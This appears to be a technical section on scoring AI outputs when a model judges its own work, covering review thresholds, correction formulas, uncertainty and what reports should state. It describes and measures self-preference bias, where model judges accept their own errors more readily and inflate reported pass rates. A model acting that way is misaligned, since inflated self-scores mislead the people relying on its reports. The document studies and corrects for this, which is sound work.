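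An evaluator can leave some cases to a person. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, show that the best policy has two thresholds if the evaluator's score w is a reliable probability that the output is correct. Suppose a thorough check by a person counts as a loss of 1, a wrong acceptance as 20 and a wrong rejection as 4. Accepting has an expected loss of 20 × (1 − w), which is lower than the loss from checking only if w is above 0.95. Rejecting has an expected loss of 4 × w, which is lower only if w is below 0.25. The person checks the outputs that score between 0.25 and 0.95.

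A model that is overconfident about its own work will score too many wrong outputs above the upper threshold. To correct for this, the algorithm that Kiyani and colleagues propose also sends a small random share of the clear cases to the thorough check and adjusts the thresholds based on the results. *JuryProbe* (2026) applies a similar idea to fact-checking panels and checks their acceptances against evidence when the risk of shared error is high.

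For feedback to the actor, the same model in a fresh conversation is a sensible start, because it is cheap to run and a false rejection usually leads only to another attempt. It works best when it can run tests or consult sources that the actor didn't write. Measuring verifier gain on a labelled sample shows whether the loop is worth running. If the actor is a strong reasoning model, the gain may well be close to zero, and the next thing to try is an evaluator whose own solutions look different from the actor's. Whichever model gives the feedback, a different evaluator should produce the final score, because the actor has had several attempts at satisfying the first one.

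## Correcting and reporting a score when the same model must be used

A team may have to use the actor's own model as the evaluator, either because confidential data must stay with one provider or because the alternatives are so much weaker that they would miss most of the actor's errors. Changes to the procedure can prevent some scoring errors, and the team can use a labelled sample of the actor's outputs to correct statistically for the rest.

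### Changes to the procedure

The evaluator should work in a fresh conversation, with the task description and files that the actor had, and should not be told who did the work. The fresh conversation prevents the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found when a model rated a patch in its own earlier turn, and withholding authorship prevents a usually smaller effect. Neither change gives the evaluator knowledge that the actor lacked, and neither does having it solve the task first.

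When a program can check part of the work, it should do so instead of the model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues that self-improving agents need deterministic guardrails, meaning checks that always give the same verdict on the same work. Its evidence comes from agents and judges in a single model family, so it can't show whether other families have the same problems.

The benefit of such checks is easy to calculate. Suppose that tests catch a share c of the actor's wrong outputs, and that the evaluator rejects a share t of the wrong outputs that pass the tests. If an output has to pass both, then

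**combined TNR = c + (1 − c) × t**

Actor A in the previous section's invented example succeeds on 70% of its tasks. As its own judge, it has a TPR of 0.97 and a TNR of 0.55, and it reports a pass rate of 81.4%. Suppose that tests catch 60% of its wrong outputs without rejecting any correct ones, and that A rejects 40% of the rest, which is below its usual 55% because errors that survive testing tend to be subtler. The combined TNR is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76, and the reported pass rate falls to 75.1%. Someone other than the actor should write the tests.

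For everything else, the model should answer narrow yes/no questions. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation* found less self-preference with these than with pairwise choices. Their main advantage over direct scores is that every answer is right or wrong, so a team can count the errors.

### Measuring the bias without human labels

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* describes an automated way to measure remaining self-preference. GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 other models' answers to 100 everyday prompts, rating five qualities from 0 to 10. Two answers to a prompt counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones by other models, seeing every pair in both orders. The researchers measured how often it chose its own answer both times,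 then subtracted a baseline, the rate at which it chose a designated answer both times when neither was its own.

LongCat-Flash-Chat had the largest bias, at 30.7 points. It chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest bias against its own answers, at −22.9 points. The bias was statistically significant for 17 of the 20 models. Eight of these favoured their own answers and nine favoured other models'. Scoring the answers cost about $78, whereas the researchers estimate that human scoring would have cost at least $5,000.

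The pairs may not have been as equal as the method requires. The two scoring models differed by more than 0.25 on over half of the individual answers, though averaging their scores reduces the error. When three people grouped similar answers by quality, their groups matched the automatic classification for 79.8% of pairs, in a sample chosen to be difficult. If the scoring models underrate a judge's answers, the method will count the judge's deserved preference for them as bias.

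The baseline also does not cancel a judge's general preferences for length or style, although the researchers say it does. It removes only the effect of inconsistency. It counts each pair of outside answers in both directions, so it equals half the share of pairs on which the judge chooses the same answer in both orders. Llama 3.2 3B almost never did, so both of its rates were 0.7% and its measured bias was close to zero. A perfectly consistent judge gets a baseline of 50% whatever its taste. If it always prefers the longer answer and its own are always the longest, it will choose its own every time and show a bias of 50 points, although it would favor any other model that wrote the longest answers just as much.

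The researchers also tested a remedy in which the judge picks the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer picked on most of these criteria wins. They report that it reduced bias by an average of 31.5% across four models with a large bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat's bias fell by 69.9%, so the average reduction for the other three must have been less than 20%. LongCat's remaining bias was about 9 points, still above the 8 points that the researchers treat as substantial. Asking for written reasoning sometimes raised the bias slightly, and longer reasoning hasn't reliably helped in other studies. The remedy is worth trying because it changes only the prompt, but a team that uses it still needs to measure the judge's errors.

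### Correcting the pass rate

If a team knows how often its evaluator makes each kind of error, it can work backwards from the reported pass rate to the true one. Let q be the reported pass rate and p the true success rate. Collecting the terms that contain p in the pass-rate identity gives

**q = (1 − TNR) + p × (TPR + TNR − 1)**

and solving for p gives

**p = (q + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)**

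Lee and colleagues recommend this correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. The correction works only if TPR + TNR is above 1, meaning the evaluator accepts correct outputs more often than incorrect ones.

For actor A, q is 0.814. With the error rates measured on A's own outputs, the corrected rate is (0.814 + 0.55 − 1) / 0.52 = 0.70, which matches the true rate. If the team instead used error rates measured on other models' outputs, where A has a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.80, the corrected rate would be (0.814 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.75 = 0.82, slightly further from the true rate than the uncorrected score.

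The effect on the comparison is worse. The borrowed rates are accurate for the rival, R, so the formula correctly lowers R's score from 74% to 72%. But A's apparent lead grows from 7 points to 10, although A is really 2 points behind. The labelled sample therefore has to come from the actor being scored, and comparing actors requires a separate sample for each.

The size of the mistake also depends on how good the evaluator is. With borrowed rates, the corrected score is too high by

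**[p × (TPR − borrowed TPR) + (1 − p) × (borrowed TNR − TNR)] / (borrowed TPR + borrowed TNR − 1)**

The denominator is below 1 for any imperfect evaluator, so dividing by it enlarges the mismatch. If the evaluator is weak, the mismatch can become several times larger.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* compares answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, with Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B as judges. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the uncorrected verdicts put it 12.7 points behind according to Mistral and 11.5 behind according to Gemma 4. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates increased the deficits to 33.0 and 21.8 points, with confidence intervals that excluded the true difference. This happened because both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma 3 than for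 Qwen. Favouritism wasn't responsible, since neither judge was scoring its own answers and Gemma 4 underrated a model from its own family.

Lee and colleagues show that their correction still works when the share of correct answers differs between the labelled outputs and the rest. A team can therefore include extra wrong outputs in the labelled sample to measure the TNR more precisely. But the correction assumes that the evaluator's error rates are the same in both sets. That assumption fails if the labelled outputs come from other models, because of self-preference, or if the labelled tasks are unusually hard.

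Pairwise choices have a related problem. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, studied judges that prefer elaborate answers. The usual remedy is to fit a model in which an answer's appeal is its quality plus a bonus for being elaborate. However, raising the quality of every elaborate answer by some amount and lowering the bonus by the same amount leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so the choices alone can't show how much of the appeal is quality. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons added no information about this split. The same problem arises with a bonus for the judge's own answers. Separating quality from either bonus requires outside information, such as trusted labels for some of the answers.

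### How uncertain the corrected score is

A corrected score is less certain than it looks because the error rates are estimates too. Suppose the evaluator scores n outputs, and people separately label m₁ correct and m₀ incorrect ones. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected score as

**[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀ + p² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR + TNR − 1)²**

The three terms in the brackets come from the limited number of scored outputs, the uncertainty in the TNR and the uncertainty in the TPR. Suppose A scores 1,000 of its outputs, and people label another 200, of which 140 are correct and 60 are not. The terms are then 0.00015, 0.00037 and 0.00010. Their sum divided by 0.52² is 0.0023, which gives a 95% margin of error of about ±9.4 points.

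This is worse than not using the evaluator at all, because the 200 human labels alone give A's success rate to within about ±6.4 points. The formula uses the labels only to estimate the evaluator's error rates, not as direct evidence of how often A succeeds.

Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected score is more precise than the labels alone. Even in the most favourable case, where the evaluator scores unlimited outputs and the actor succeeds half the time, an evaluator with equal TPR and TNR needs both to be above about 85%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval.

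Combining both kinds of information is usually better. Prediction-powered inference, in the version called PPI++, starts from the success rate in the labelled sample and adjusts it:

**p = labelled success rate + λ × (pass rate on other outputs − pass rate on labelled outputs)**

If the evaluator accepts fewer of the labelled outputs than of the others, the labelled sample was probably harder than average, and the estimate should go up. The weight λ depends on how closely the verdicts follow the labels, and falls towards 0 for a useless evaluator. In the example, the margin of error is about ±5.3 points, smaller than with the labels alone.

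A statistical correction can't fully make up for a judge that barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. In the biology comparison, applying the correction formula with separate error rates for each actor gave intervals too wide to be useful, such as −64 to +53 points. PPI++ put the right model ahead, but it estimated the lead at about 14 points when the true lead was 4.8, and most of its intervals excluded the true difference.

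*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for cases with few labels. Maximum likelihood estimation finds the success rate, TPR and TNR that together make the observed labels and verdicts most probable, but with few labels the estimated TPR and TNR can be implausible. The method therefore restricts each of these two rates to a 75% credible interval, a range that contains the rate with 75% probability given the labels. For example, if A rejected 33 of 60 incorrect outputs, its estimated TNR would have to lie between about 48% and 62%.

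The restriction reduces random error but introduces bias if the true rate lies outside the range. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe answers, the method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, equivalent to having about 10% more labels. A version that estimates error rates separately for different levels of the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

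When the same model does the task and scores it, the ranges must come from that model's own outputs. A has a TNR of 80% on other models' work but 55% on its own, so a range based on the 80% would probably exclude the 55%. The reported tests used different models as judge and actor.

### How many labels the evaluator can save

Verdicts can replace only some of the labels, however a team combines the two. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that **if the judge is no more accurate than the model it scores, its verdicts can at best halve the number of labels needed**, no matter how many verdicts it gives. This result applies when every output is either right or wrong, the judge accepts or rejects each one, the labelled outputs are a random sample, and the estimate has to be correct on average.

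The number of labels that a judge's verdicts can replace depends on the correlation ρ between the verdicts and the labels. With unlimited verdicts, each label gives as much precision as 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels used alone. Suppose an actor is right on 90 of 100 tasks, and two judges each give ten wrong verdicts. The first judge accepts every output, so it agrees with the labels 90% of the time, but its verdicts contain no information and don't reduce the number of labels needed. The second rejects all ten wrong outputs and also ten correct ones. Its ρ² is 0.44, so each label gives as much precision as 1.8 labels used alone. No judge with ten wrong verdicts could do better on this actor.

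The limit matters for same-model evaluation because the evaluator and the actor have the same ability. An evaluator that solves each task again and compares answers is, on average, as accurate at the task as the actor. But a model can be better at checking than at solving, in which case the limit may not apply. A, for example, judges its own work correctly 84% of the time but answers only 70% of its tasks correctly. Each label is still worth only 1.6 labels. If A's verdicts kept the same error rates but A succeeded on more than about 95% of its tasks, it would give more wrong verdicts than wrong answers, and the limit would apply. The limit is therefore most likely to apply to strong actors.

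Dorner and colleagues measured the saving on MMLU and MT-Bench. It rarely exceeded a factor of two, and did so only when leading models of the time judged much weaker ones, a difference in strength that doesn't exist when a model judges its own work.

Adding code-based checks can raise the saving above a factor of two, because the combined verdicts can be much more accurate than the model's own. With the tests described earlier, each label for A would be worth about 2.5 labels. Shen and colleagues' method accepts some bias, so the limit doesn't apply to it, but its reported gains are modest.

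### What to report

A reader can't judge a same-model score without knowing how well the evaluator scores the actor's work. The table lists what a report should state, with invented actors A and R as examples.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Both models and their versions | A is both actor and evaluator, in the same dated version |
| Shared or fresh conversation | Fresh conversation, with no author named |
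| Source of the reference labels | Two people labelled 200 outputs by each actor without seeing the verdicts |
| TPR and TNR on the evaluator's own outputs | 136 of 140 (97%) and 33 of 60 (55%) |
| TPR and TNR on other models' outputs | 137 of 144 (95%) and 45 of 56 (80%) |
| Self-preference, with its interval | A accepts its own errors 12 points more often than others' errors on the same tasks (95% interval 3 to 21) |
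| Reported and corrected scores | A: 81.4%, corrected to 70% ± 5; R: 74.0%, corrected to 72% ± 4 |
| Ranking under a second evaluator | A ranks itself first; a weaker outside model ranks R first, by 0.9 points |

The model versions matter because a provider may update a model without changing its name, after which the measured error rates may no longer apply. Giving counts as well as percentages lets readers see when a rate is based on few examples. With 33 rejections among 60 incorrect outputs, the 95% confidence interval for the TNR runs from about 42% to 67%.

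The report needs both the error rates and the self-preference estimate. A's TNR is 25 points lower on its own work than on R's, and that whole gap affects the ranking. The self-preference estimate of 12 points is only the part of the gap that remains when A's TNR on its own work is compared with its TNR on other models' work on the same tasks.

Researchers should also disclose where the labels came from. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* states that people scored only 15 of its 54 code-quality cases. A model calibrated against those scores labelled the other 39, so most of the agreement the paper reports is between two models. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes a checklist for researchers to state whether an LLM judged other models' outputs, labelled other text, or did both. Readers can then tell whether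 a model also helped produce the reference labels.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* adds that a report should name the correction method and state which sources of randomness its intervals account for. An interval that accounts only for randomness in the choice of tasks will be too narrow if the error rates come from a small labelled sample. When both actors have done the same tasks, the interval for the difference between their scores should be based on task-by-task comparisons.

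When the evaluator's error rates are high or differ between actors, the same paper recommends weakening the claim rather than looking for a correction that gives a clearer result. In the example, the corrected scores overlap and the second evaluator ranks the actors in the opposite order, so the report should state that the data don't show which actor is better.
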